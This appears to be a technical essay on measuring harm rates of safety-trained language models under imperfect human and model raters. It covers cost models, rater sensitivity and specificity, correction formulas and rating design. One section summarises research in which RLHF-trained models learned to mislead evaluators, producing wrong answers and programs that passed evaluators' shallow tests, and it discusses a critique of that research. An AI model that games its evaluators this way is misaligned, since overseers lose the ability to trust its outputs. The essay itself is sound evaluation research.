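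Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the conversations chosen as harmless and sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Produced nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it |
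| Harmful | 43.7% | Answered the hostile request or expressed a harmful opinion |

The crowdworkers were asked which response was less harmful, and a row of punctuation marks is less harmful than a racist joke, so they were right to choose it. These figures therefore don't show that they mistook unhelpfulness for safety. A developer would be wrong to treat "less harmful" as "harmless", or a harmless failure as a good response. If a developer used all the chosen responses as examples of safe ones, a cost model would learn to give many harmful responses low costs.

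However, the harmful share may be too high. Some crowdworkers asked innocent questions, such as what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The audit counted a response as acceptable only if the model refused to engage or explained the harm, so it may have counted normal answers to these questions as harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled each conversation only once, so their own labels contain an unknown amount of error.

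The researchers then trained three small, older models on the dataset. These models refused 44% to 63% of unsafe prompts, compared with at most 1.4% for versions trained only on the helpful part of it. But the models trained on the full dataset also refused 16% to 34% of safe prompts, and "sorry" appeared in 20% of one model's responses, often in statements that it did not understand. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the apparent gain in safety may have been failure to understand.

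Some faults in training data would show up in a comparison with human raters. One of the trained models refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" but only 20% of those containing "older". If a cost model learned the same association, it would give positive costs to harmless responses about African Americans. Most raters would probably mark those responses harmless, disagreeing with the cost model.

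### The developers' answer key

A developer that screens raters against its own answer key, as Safe RLHF's researchers did, can end up favouring raters who share its mistakes. Suppose a test has 50 questions and a pass mark of 90%, and the key is wrong on five questions. A candidate who answers all 50 correctly will match the key on 45, exactly the pass mark, and would fail with one mistake on a question the key gets right. A candidate who shares the key's five errors can make five other mistakes and still pass.

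Later quality checks can also lead raters to make the same errors. In Safe RLHF, the annotation firm's staff collected raters' questions and discussed them with the researchers in frequent, sometimes daily, meetings. This helps make labels consistent, but it gives every rater the same answer to a difficult question, even if that answer is wrong.

Screening may still make raters more accurate by removing careless ones. Suppose it lowers their error rate from 15% to 8%, while the share of responses on which they and the cost model are both wrong rises from 3% to 6%. If the cost model errs on 10% of responses, its measured disagreement with the raters falls from 19% to 6%. The comparison overstated the cost model's error rate before screening and understates it afterward, even though the raters have improved.

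The figures in this example are invented, and we don't know how often this happens in practice. Raters may come to agree more with the answer key because they have learned the correct answers or because they have learned the key's mistakes. To find out which, people who had no part in writing the key would have to check it.

### Training against the cost model

The third route affects which responses raters see. Training removes harmful responses that the cost model scores as harmful, so those it mistakenly scores as safe make up a growing share of the harmful responses that remain. Raters similar to those who supplied the training labels may miss them too.

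In the invented example below, the raters and the cost model don't change and never mark a harmless response as harmful. Training removes 96% of the harmful responses that the cost model catches and none of those it misses.

| Out of 1,000 responses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 68 |
| Cost model misses | 50 | 50 |
| Raters miss | 50 | 26 |
| Both miss | 25 | 25 |
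| True gap | 5% | 5% |
| Measured gap | 5% | 2.6% |

The raters miss 10% of harmful responses before training and 38% afterwards, although they are just as careful and the policy hasn't become any more persuasive. The cost model repeats half of their errors before training and 96% afterwards. The measured gap is correct before training, but afterwards it shows only about half of the cost model's error.

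#### An experiment on correctness

Training could also make individual mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with questions about long stories and with programming problems. They measured whether people could recognise correct answers, not harm.

The researchers trained small language models with automatic rewards that imitated human approval. For the story questions, they tried one reward model trained on general preferences and another trained on judgements of similar answers. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program.

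| Task | Evaluators' error, before → after training | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The right-hand column covers only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come simply from more wrong answers. Evaluators approved more answers overall, although the models were barely more accurate after training.

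The programming task also gives unusually direct evidence of shared error. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, while the programs' actual correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

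#### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) found serious problems in the story experiments. The reward models never saw the stories, and the model in training saw only a short opening section. In about 86% to 88% of cases, this section didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

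Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward, this time using a newer model, giving it the full stories and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the poor accuracy, but the newer model or the added reasoning also mattered.

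In a reply published with the critique, the original team defended the design by arguing that developers often shorten long texts, and that a reward model without the story imitates a person who has no time to check it. This reasonably describes some human supervision, but it means the result is evidence about training with a badly informed reward rather than RLHF in general.

The critique doesn't settle whether training a model makes people worse at spotting its errors. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the wrong answers their model still gave after training could have been more convincing than those it gave before. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, although they found that about a third of its problem descriptions were cut short.

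*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction but made misleading language more common in a test about marketplace products. The study concerned truthfulness, not harm, and evaluators may have noticed the misleading language and still given high satisfaction scores.

Applying these results to harm ratings is an inference, and it seems strongest for harms that raters can't verify from the text, such as bad medical advice. A cost model then lacks the information it needs to score the response, just as the reward models did when they weren't given the stories. The inference seems weaker for open threats or slurs, which most raters would recognise however the policy had learned to phrase the rest of its response.

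### Telling the three routes apart

To separate the effects of the raters, the guideline and the training, a developer could collect responses to the same prompts before and after training and have people rate each set under three conditions:

| Raters | Guideline | What this condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original raters | Original | The usual comparison |
| Fresh raters, hired without the developers' answer key | Original | Habits and mistakes of the original raters, including those from screening |
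| Fresh raters, hired without the developers' answer key | Written independently | Mistakes in the original guideline |

The people who write the second guideline should start from the same short definition of harm, without seeing the first guideline or the cost model's scores. Otherwise, a change in the measured gap could come from a new definition. Randomly assigning the fresh raters to the two guidelines would help avoid mistaking differences between raters for effects of the guidelines.

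If the cost model disagreed more often with fresh raters than with the original raters, that wouldn't be enough to prove that the original raters shared its errors. Fresh raters may make more careless mistakes because nobody has screened them. Neither disagreement rate has to match the cost model's true error rate, either. If the cost model and both groups of raters each err on 10% of responses, the cost model could disagree with the original raters on 4% of responses and with fresh raters, whose errors are independent of its own, on 18%.

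The developer therefore needs a slower review of some responses, by people with enough time and knowledge to check the facts. The review has to include responses on which the raters and the cost model agree, because that is where their shared errors are. In the 4% case, 1,000 responses would contain 40 disagreements, and the cost model would be wrong on 20 of them. Reviewers who looked only at those 40 would conclude that it errs on 2% of responses. The cost model's other 80 errors would be among the 960 agreements, and a random sample of 200 agreements would contain about 17 of them.

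The developer can use this review to estimate what share of each group's errors the cost model repeats. If that share is lower for fresh raters using the original guideline than for the original raters, this would suggest that some shared errors come from the original raters' habits or from how they were screened. A further drop among fresh raters using the new guideline would suggest that the original guideline also contributed. To separate habits from screening, the developer would need another group of fresh raters who had passed the original hiring test.

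If the share rises after training in every condition, training has probably left the policy with faults that people in general tend to miss. If it rises only for the original raters or guideline, the policy has more likely learned to exploit mistakes specific to them.

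## Rating errors in the harm rates of safety-trained models

Developers often measure the effect of safety training by the share of a model's responses that people label harmful. A harmless response wrongly flagged offsets a harmful one missed, but the errors cancel out overall only if both kinds are equally common. Safety training shifts the balance toward false alarms, because it leaves few harmful responses to miss and many harmless ones to flag.

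### From the true rate to the observed one

Let $p$ be the true harm rate, the share of responses that a perfect rater would mark harmful under the stated definition. Real raters mark a share

$$q = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

The measured harm rate is the share of responses that are harmful and that raters catch, plus the share that are harmless and that raters wrongly flag. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Comparison requires valid measurement* for the success rate of attacks on language models, whether a person or another model decides which attacks succeeded.

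The two imaginary raters from earlier sections had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. Suppose raters like them label a policy before and after training:

| Share of all responses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 50% | 2% |
| Harmful and caught | 42.5% | 1.7% |
| Harmless but flagged | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| **Observed harm rate** | **44.0%** | **4.6%** |

The true rate fell by 48 points and the observed rate by 39.4. If the raters' error rates stay the same, the observed fall equals the true fall multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J), which is 0.82 here. The observed fall is therefore 18% too small, while the observed final rate is 2.3 times the true one. Training removed 96% of the harmful responses, but the figure calculated from the labels is 89%.

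These raters would report a harm rate of 3% for a policy that never did any harm. Their two kinds of error cancel exactly when the true rate is

$$p = \frac{1-\text{specificity}}{(1-\text{specificity})+(1-\text{sensitivity})} = \frac{0.03}{0.03+0.15} = 16.7\%$$

If raters' error rates are fixed, there is one true harm rate at which the harmful responses they miss and the harmless ones they wrongly flag cancel out. Above that rate, their ratings understate harm, and below it they overstate it. The same raters can therefore make an untrained policy look slightly safer than it is and a well-trained one look more harmful.

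### One cost model, two groups of raters

Now suppose a cost model reports a harm rate of 1% for the trained policy, whose true rate is 2%. The true harm-rate gap is −1 point, because the cost model finds only half as much harm as there is. The measured gap depends on who supplies the labels:

| Labels | Observed harm rate | Harm-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 2.0% | −1.0 points |
| Sensitivity 85%, specificity 97% | 4.6% | −3.6 points |
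| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 99.9% | 1.1% | −0.1 points |

The first group of raters makes the cost model look more than three times as far off as it is. The second makes it look almost perfect, because these raters also miss half the harm. Yet the second group is more accurate overall, mislabeling about 11 responses in 1,000, compared with about 32 for the first.

Having three raters vote on each response would help with the first group but not the second. If the raters err independently, a majority vote raises the first group's sensitivity to 94% and its specificity to 99.7%, so the observed rate drops to 2.1% and the gap to −1.1 points. In the second group, each rater has a 50% chance of catching a harmful response, and so does the majority. But the vote removes nearly all the false alarms, so the observed rate becomes 1.0% and the gap disappears.

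These gaps are the same whether or not the raters and the cost model miss the same responses. Suppose the cost model flags 10 of the 20 harmful responses in 1,000 and nothing else. If the second group catches the same 10 and flags one harmless response, it disagrees with the cost model on one response. If it catches the other 10 and flags the same harmless response, it disagrees on 21. The harm-rate gap is −0.1 percentage points in both cases.

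### Working back from an observed rate

Solving the formula for $p$ gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers, but it also works for human raters.

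In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers labelled 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses harmful. Dai and colleagues did not measure the crowdworkers' sensitivity or specificity, so all the error rates in this table are assumptions:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Implied true harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 100% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 98% | 0.6% |
| 85% | 97% | Below zero |

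The last row is impossible, because raters with a specificity of 97% would flag about 3% of responses even if none were harmful. Ignoring chance variation, the crowdworkers' specificity on Beaver-v3's responses must have been at least 97.55%. The published figure doesn't set a minimum for their sensitivity.

Alpaca-7B's rate of 53.08% limits how much harm the crowdworkers could have missed, at least for that model. If they had caught only half of all harmful responses, they could hardly have labelled 53% of responses harmful, even if every response was. The first row can therefore be right only if they missed harm more often in Beaver-v3's responses than in Alpaca-7B's. If they had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% on both models, Alpaca-7B's true rate was about 65%, and training cut the harm rate by about 65 points rather than the 51 that the labels show.

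#### Sampling uncertainty

The 2.45% also comes from a limited set of prompts, and Dai and colleagues don't give its size. These are 95% intervals for two assumed sizes:

| Number of responses | Observed rate | True rate if sensitivity is 50% and specificity 100% | True rate if sensitivity is 80% and specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7% to 3.6% | 3.3% to 7.2% | 0% to 2.1% |
| 200 | 1.0% to 5.7% | 2.1% to 11.3% | 0% to 4.7% |

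With 1,000 responses, the intervals in the last two columns don't overlap, so the choice of error rates affects the estimates more than sampling variation does.

The table uses fixed error rates, but a developer has to estimate them from a sample. Suppose raters wrongly flag 10 of 500 responses known to be harmless. Their estimated specificity is 98%, with an interval of about 96.4% to 98.9%. Even if the observed rate of 2.45% were exact and sensitivity were exactly 80%, the true rate could be anything from zero to 1.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends intervals that cover uncertainty in both the observed rate and the error rates.

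The estimate gets worse as harm gets rarer. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, warns that when only about one report in a thousand is a real case, false alarms outnumber true cases and the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. The study applied the correction only to reports that had passed a first search, 78% of which were real cases. If 0.1% of a policy's responses are harmful, even raters with 99.9% specificity would raise about as many false alarms as there are harmful responses.

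An observed rate of zero isn't reassuring if sensitivity is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge that caught roughly a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions, and reported no defects in one test. The formula can't correct a zero upwards, whatever the sensitivity. But if raters with a sensitivity of 20% found nothing harmful in 200 responses, their long-run flagging rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and the true harm rate as high as 7.4%.

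### When training changes the responses

So far we have assumed that raters judge the policy equally well before and after training. That may be unrealistic, because training changes what harmful responses look like.

While attacking their own models, Dai and colleagues found a type of response they call "partial harmfulness", which they regard as an intermediate stage toward a model that is both helpful and harmless. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, for example, Beaver-v1 declined to answer, described which weapons would suit which situations, and then declined again. A hurried rater could easily see the refusal and miss the description of weapons.

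Suppose training produces only this change of style. The true harm rate stays at 20%, but the raters' sensitivity falls from 85% to 50% while their specificity stays at 97%. The observed harm rate then falls from 19.4% to 12.4%, a drop of 7 points that occurs only because raters miss more of the harmful responses. A cost model that correctly estimated 20% both times would appear to have missed an improvement.

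If training does remove most of the harm, a change in specificity matters more than a change in sensitivity. In the earlier example, where the true rate falls to 2%, a drop in sensitivity from 85% to 50% would lower the final observed rate only from 4.6% to 3.9%, while a drop in specificity from 97% to 90% would raise it to 11.5%. Specificity could drop if the trained policy gave more harmless answers on alarming subjects.

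Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. A judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly but reports success rates of 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second. A developer who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this difference. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two automatic judges often mistook a distinctive kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

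Some evidence suggests that training a model can reduce people's sensitivity to its errors, but this evidence concerns wrong answers, not harm. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators caught a smaller share of a model's wrong answers after the model was trained than before. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often, so the loss of sensitivity probably depends on how faulty the reward is.

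#### Looking for something rare

Raters may also change their standards when harm becomes rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly with visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The average increase in reluctance may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. In some earlier experiments, the share of targets that people missed rose from 10% to 30% or 40%.

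The shift was stronger when people learned after each attempt whether they had been right. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without such feedback, they shifted the opposite way and began to count more borderline items as members of the rare category.

Harm raters seldom get immediate feedback, and judging a short response is more like sorting than searching, so they might start to flag milder responses as a policy improves. That would hide some of the improvement. Finding one dangerous sentence in a long answer is closer to searching, and there raters might miss more harmful responses as the policy improves. Nobody in these studies rated chatbot responses, so both predictions are untested. Neither shift would create a difference between the two policies' ratings if raters saw their responses mixed in one queue.

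#### Correcting two policies with one set of error rates

Applying the inverse formula with the same error rates for both models can make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, simulated a judge whose Youden's J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on another. Correcting both models' results with shared error rates biased the comparison more than using the judge's uncorrected verdicts, because the formula divides any mismatch in the error rates by a small J.

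Fiedler found the same problem with real answers to biology questions. Two judges had J values of 0.09 and 0.18 on answers from the language model Gemma 3, and 0.38 and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence. The judges were language models deciding whether answers were correct, but the algebra is the same for people rating harm.

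### Two people and a model judge

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much a harm rate can depend on one person. The researchers studied how early in a response a classifier can predict that it will be harmful. They collected 41,944 responses from seven open-weight models and used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge whether each one complied with a malicious request.

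To check the judge, they took 150 responses from each model and had two people label all 1,050. The first person marked 161 harmful (15.3%), the second marked 103 (9.8%), and the judge marked 163 (15.5%). The two people agreed on 92.57% of responses, with a kappa of 0.66. The published totals and agreement rates are enough to work out who disagreed with whom:

| Pair | Both mark harmful | Only the first-named | Only the second-named | Disagreement | Difference in harm rate |
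|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and person 1 | 138 | 25 | 23 | 4.6% | 0.2 points |
| Judge and person 2 | 94 | 69 | 9 | 7.4% | 5.7 points |
| Person 1 and person 2 | 93 | 68 | 10 | 7.4% | 5.5 points |

The gap between the judge's harm rate and the human rater's is 30 times as large with person 2's gold labels as with person 1's, although the judge's disagreement on individual responses is less than twice as large. The judge disagrees with person 1 on 48 responses, but 25 of these disagreements go one way and 23 the other, so they almost cancel out in the harm rate. Nearly all its disagreements with person 2 go in the same direction.

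The imbalance between the two people is far too large to be luck and suggests they had different thresholds. If person 1 was right, person 2 had a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 99%. If person 2 was right, person 1 had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 93%. The paper calls person 2 "stricter", which must mean stricter about what counts as harmful, since this person passed more responses. With only two people and no third review, the study can't show whose threshold fits the definition better.

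Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that the judge agreed with people well enough to label the whole collection. That level of agreement is reasonable for training a classifier, but it leaves the harm rate uncertain by several percentage points.

#### A sample with too much harm

The 1,050 responses can't have been a simple random sample from each model. The judge marked 3.66% of the whole collection harmful, so about 38 harmful verdicts would be expected in the sample, but there were 163. The researchers don't explain the difference. The 15.3% and 9.8% are therefore not estimates of how often these models do harm, and any correction to the 3.66% depends on how the researchers chose the sample.

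One approach assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity in the sample also hold for the whole collection. With person 1's labels as the truth, these are 86% and 97%, and the inverse formula gives a true harm rate of 1.0%. With person 2's labels, the judge wrongly flags 7.3% of harmless responses. That is twice the share of all responses it flagged in the whole collection, so the formula gives a negative rate. At least by person 2's standard, the judge must have wrongly flagged a larger share of harmless responses in the sample than in the whole collection.

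If the researchers deliberately included more of the responses that the judge had flagged, a different calculation is correct. Person 1 confirmed 85% of the judge's harmful verdicts and found harm in 2.6% of the responses it had passed. Applying these shares to the whole collection gives a harm rate of 5.6%. Person 2's labels give 3.1%. Person 1's labels for the same 1,050 responses therefore give an estimate of either 1.0% or 5.6%, depending on how the researchers drew the sample.

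### Disputed responses in DisaBench

*DisaBench* reports a harm rate of 17.5% before a fifth rater settled the disputed cases and 23.6% afterwards, but the two rates have different denominators. Three models each answered 175 prompts, and two of four raters labelled each of the 525 responses. The two raters agreed on 382 responses and labelled 67 of those harmful, so the first rate is $67/382$, or 17.5%. The fifth rater labelled 57 of the other 143 harmful, so the second rate is $(67+57)/525$, or 23.6%.

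The first figure leaves out the disputed responses, which the fifth rater marked harmful 40% of the time. Keeping all 525 responses in the denominator shows how much depends on that one person:

| How the disputed responses count | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All harmless | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| As the fifth rater decided | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| All harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

The fifth rater had experience of red teaming but not of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own disability matched the subject. If those raters were right, 23.6% is too low. The fifth rater also saw only disputed cases, so could not catch any harm that both original raters missed in the 315 responses they agreed were safe.

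Comparisons between the models were more stable than the rates. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest harm rate and Phi-4 the lowest, both among responses the raters agreed on (25.8% and 10.1%) and after the fifth rater's decisions (32.0% and 16.0%). Both rates rose by about 6 points, so the difference between the two models hardly changed. However, each rate after adjudication is based on only 175 responses, and the 95% interval for Phi-4's rate is about 11% to 22%.

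The four raters also differed in how severely they judged the prompts. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, so a fixed cut-off would give different harm rates for different raters. But they ranked the 12 categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The paper also reports that each rater gave the highest scores to categories close to their own disability, which is hard to reconcile with those rankings.

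This result doesn't directly apply to the responses. The correlation compares averages over at least 10 prompts per category, and averaging hides disagreements about single prompts. On whether a response was harmful, the raters' average kappa was only 0.31, and it was 0.09 for responses that might express pity. Some of that disagreement was probably about which responses were more harmful, not just about how harmful a response had to be to count as harmful.

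A large gap can also come from an automatic model that misses harmful responses. The researchers ran two automatic classifiers, one from OpenAI and one for hate speech, which flagged only 1% and 2% of the responses that the raters had labelled harmful. A cost model that flagged equally few harmful responses and no harmless ones would give a harm rate below 1%. That would be more than 12 points too low, even counting only the responses that the raters agreed were harmful.

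## Designing and correcting a comparison with imperfect ratings

Some rating errors are easier to prevent than to correct. If raters know which responses come from the safety-trained policy, for example, no formula can later remove the effect of their expectations from the ratings. A developer can estimate other errors from the ratings, but only if several people rated the same responses and the project kept each person's ratings.

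### Collecting the ratings

A developer can measure the gap between a cost model and human raters in six steps:

1. Write down the definition of harm, the cut-off and the rules for hard cases before collecting any ratings. A developer who picks the cut-off afterwards may choose, even without meaning to, the one that makes the cost model look best.
2. Hide the policy's name, the stage of training and the cost model's score from raters, and mix responses from before and after training in one queue. Raters who expect the trained policy to be safer may pass its borderline responses, and raters who see a score may copy it.
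3. Have at least three people rate each response without consulting each other. With a single rating, nobody can tell an unusual opinion from a common one.
4. Keep every rating, with a code for the person who gave it. A file of majority labels can't show that one strict rater caused half the disagreements.
5. Take extra responses from the groups where harm and disputes are most likely. In a random sample of 1,000 responses from a policy with a harm rate of 1%, only about 10 would be harmful, too few to show how often the cost model misses harm.
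6. Weight the results back to the policy's full set of responses, because the extra harmful cases in the sample would otherwise inflate the harm rate.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* uses both blinding and deliberate sampling. The three authors who rated its 150 responses saw only the user's message and the response, not which of 11 models had written it, at what point in training, or how the language-model judge had scored it. To get a wide range of harm, they made responses from the last third of training three times as likely to be sampled. This is a good way to test a judge, but an unweighted harm rate from such a sample would not be a sound estimate of how often the models produce harmful responses.

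#### Weighting the sample back

The invented example below shows how much the weights matter. A policy has produced 10,000 responses, and raters label 1,000 of them, oversampling the groups the cost model scores highest. Each rated response represents either two or 18 responses in the full set, depending on its group.

| Cost | Responses | Rated | Rated harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
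| Above zero | 300 | 150 | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| From −1 to zero | 700 | 350 | 35 | 2 | 70 |
| Below −1 | 9,000 | 500 | 5 | 18 | 90 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **1,000** | **130** | | **340** |

In the raw sample, the cost model flags 15% of responses and the raters flag 13%, so the cost model seems to overestimate harm by 2 points. After weighting, the cost model's harm rate is 3% and the raters' is 3.4%, so it underestimates harm by 0.4 points. Disagreement on individual responses falls from 10% to 2.8%.

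Weighting also makes a few ratings very influential. The five harmful labels in the third row account for more than a quarter of the estimated harm, and the 95% interval for that row runs from about 40 to 210 harmful responses. If raters wrongly flag 1% of harmless responses, all five could be false alarms. Without them, the harm rate would be 2.5%, and the cost model would again overstate harm. More people should therefore review those five responses to catch false alarms, and a random share of the other 495 to catch missed harm.

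Disputed responses are harder to sample in advance because nobody knows which they are until the first ratings arrive. A developer can collect two or three ratings of every response and then add more for the disputed ones, as long as some of the responses that raters agreed on also get more ratings.

### What more raters buy

If three raters each mislabel 10% of responses independently, their majority is wrong when two or all three of them are wrong:

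$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

The majority label therefore has an error rate of 2.8%, which would fall to 0.9% with five raters. A cost model that also errs on 10% of responses would disagree with the label on 18% of responses with one rater, 12.2% with three and 10.7% with five.

This calculation assumes that every response is equally hard, which is unlikely. Suppose raters mislabel 2% of easy responses, which make up four-fifths of the set, and 42% of hard ones. Their average error rate is still 10%, but voting helps much less:

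| Raters per response | Majority error, all responses equally hard | Majority error, one-fifth of responses hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 7.1% |

Majority voting almost eliminates mistakes on easy responses, but on hard ones the majority is still wrong 38% of the time with three raters and 35% with five. A developer who assumes that three votes reduce the error rate to 2.8% could badly underestimate it. Extra raters add little on easy responses once two or three people have agreed, whereas specialist knowledge or a clearer rule may help with the hard ones.

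For numerical ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published it in 1910. If one rating has reliability $R$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

Solving the formula for $k$ gives the number of raters needed to reach a chosen reliability:

$$k = \frac{R_k(1-R)}{R(1-R_k)}$$

The three psychiatrists' severity ratings had a single-rater reliability of 0.186, so a developer would need 18 such psychiatrists per response to reach a reliability of 0.80. Reaching the same reliability would take 12 raters from the crowd that rated the 350 chatbot conversations, where two raters correlated at about 0.25, but only one of the chemical and biological experts.

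The formula assumes that new raters resemble the old ones and that their errors are independent. It also treats all disagreement as noise, so where raters disagree about values, the whole distribution of ratings is more informative than an average.

### More responses or more raters?

With a fixed budget, every additional rating of one response means one less rating of another. Take the two imaginary raters with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%, add a third like them, and suppose that the policy's true harm rate is 2%. A developer can pay for 3,000 ratings:

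| Use of 3,000 ratings | Expected harm rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 responses, one rating each | 4.6% | 3.9% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 responses, majority of three | 2.1% | 1.2% to 3.0% |

Rating more responses narrows the interval but leaves the estimate biased, because raters still mark some harmless responses as harmful. With nearly perfect raters, rating more responses would be the better choice, because repeated ratings of the same response would add almost nothing.

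*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), from Google Research, examines the same choice for a different purpose, telling a better model from a worse one. It describes simulations based on real ratings of subjective matters such as toxicity and chatbot safety. One simulated model reproduced the human ratings, and another was slightly worse. The researchers varied the budget and the number of raters per item, from 1 to 500, to see which arrangements could reliably distinguish the two models.

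*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than 10. The number needed depends on the measure. More items usually help more than more raters if a model only has to match the majority label, but extra raters matter more if it has to match the spread of opinion. The paper also reports that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for every dataset on at least one measure, almost always with more than 10 ratings per item.

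#### When the same people rate many responses

Those simulations treated ratings of different items as independent. In practice, a strict rater is strict about many responses, so 100 ratings from five people contain less information than 100 ratings from 100 people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of accounting for this in a simulation in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*.

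They resampled real ratings in three ways:

- For the 350 chatbot conversations, which all 123 raters had labelled, they drew a set of conversations and a set of raters, and kept each chosen rater's labels for all the chosen conversations.
- For comparison, they drew new raters for each item from the people who had rated it, so that no rater's habits carried over from one item to the next.
- For the collection of 107,620 online comments, where the same people had labelled batches of 20, they drew whole batches first, and then comments and raters within each batch.

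From each resampled dataset, they built a human reference, a model that resembled the raters, and a worse model with a share of its answers replaced with random ones. They repeated this 1,000 times for each budget, from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 100 raters per item. The table gives the smallest tested budget that separated the two models at the 5% significance level when 20% of the worse model's answers were random, with the number of raters per item in brackets.

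| Data | What the models had to match | Raters' habits ignored | Raters' habits included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | Most common label | 25,000 (20) | Not reached at 50,000 |
| Chatbot conversations | Distribution of labels | 1,000 (80) | 2,500 (100) |
| Online comments | Most common label | 1,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) |
| Online comments | Distribution of labels | 1,000 (8) | 2,500 (10) |

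Accounting for raters' habits raised the required budget in every row. A developer who ignores these habits will claim significant differences too often. Correcting for them requires a persistent code for each rater, which many public datasets leave out.

The chatbot results also don't fit well with the advice to favor more items over more raters per item when matching a majority label. Even with raters' habits ignored, the best arrangement used 20 raters per conversation, probably because people disagreed so much about these conversations that the majority label from three raters was unstable.

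With 100 raters per conversation, 2,500 ratings cover only 25 conversations. That may be enough to detect random errors spread evenly through a model's answers, like those introduced in the simulation, but it is too few to find rare harm reliably. If a policy's harm rate is 2%, a random set of 25 responses has a 60% chance of containing no harmful response. A cost model that misses one uncommon kind of harm could easily pass such a test.

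### Holding out one rater

Earlier examples showed that it is misleading to score a person against one other person but a model against the majority of several people. A researcher can fix this by removing one rater, combining the others' ratings into a reference, and scoring both the removed rater and the model against it, then repeating this for each rater.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* did this with its 450 ratings. The nearly equal overall alphas, 0.807 for the authors and 0.786 for the judge, hide larger differences between types of conversation:

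| Conversations | Alpha, held-out author | Alpha, judge | Average harm, authors | Average harm, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | 0.723 | 0.680 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Advice about risky behaviour | 0.796 | 0.640 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Political questions | 0.767 | 0.844 | Nearly equal | Nearly equal |

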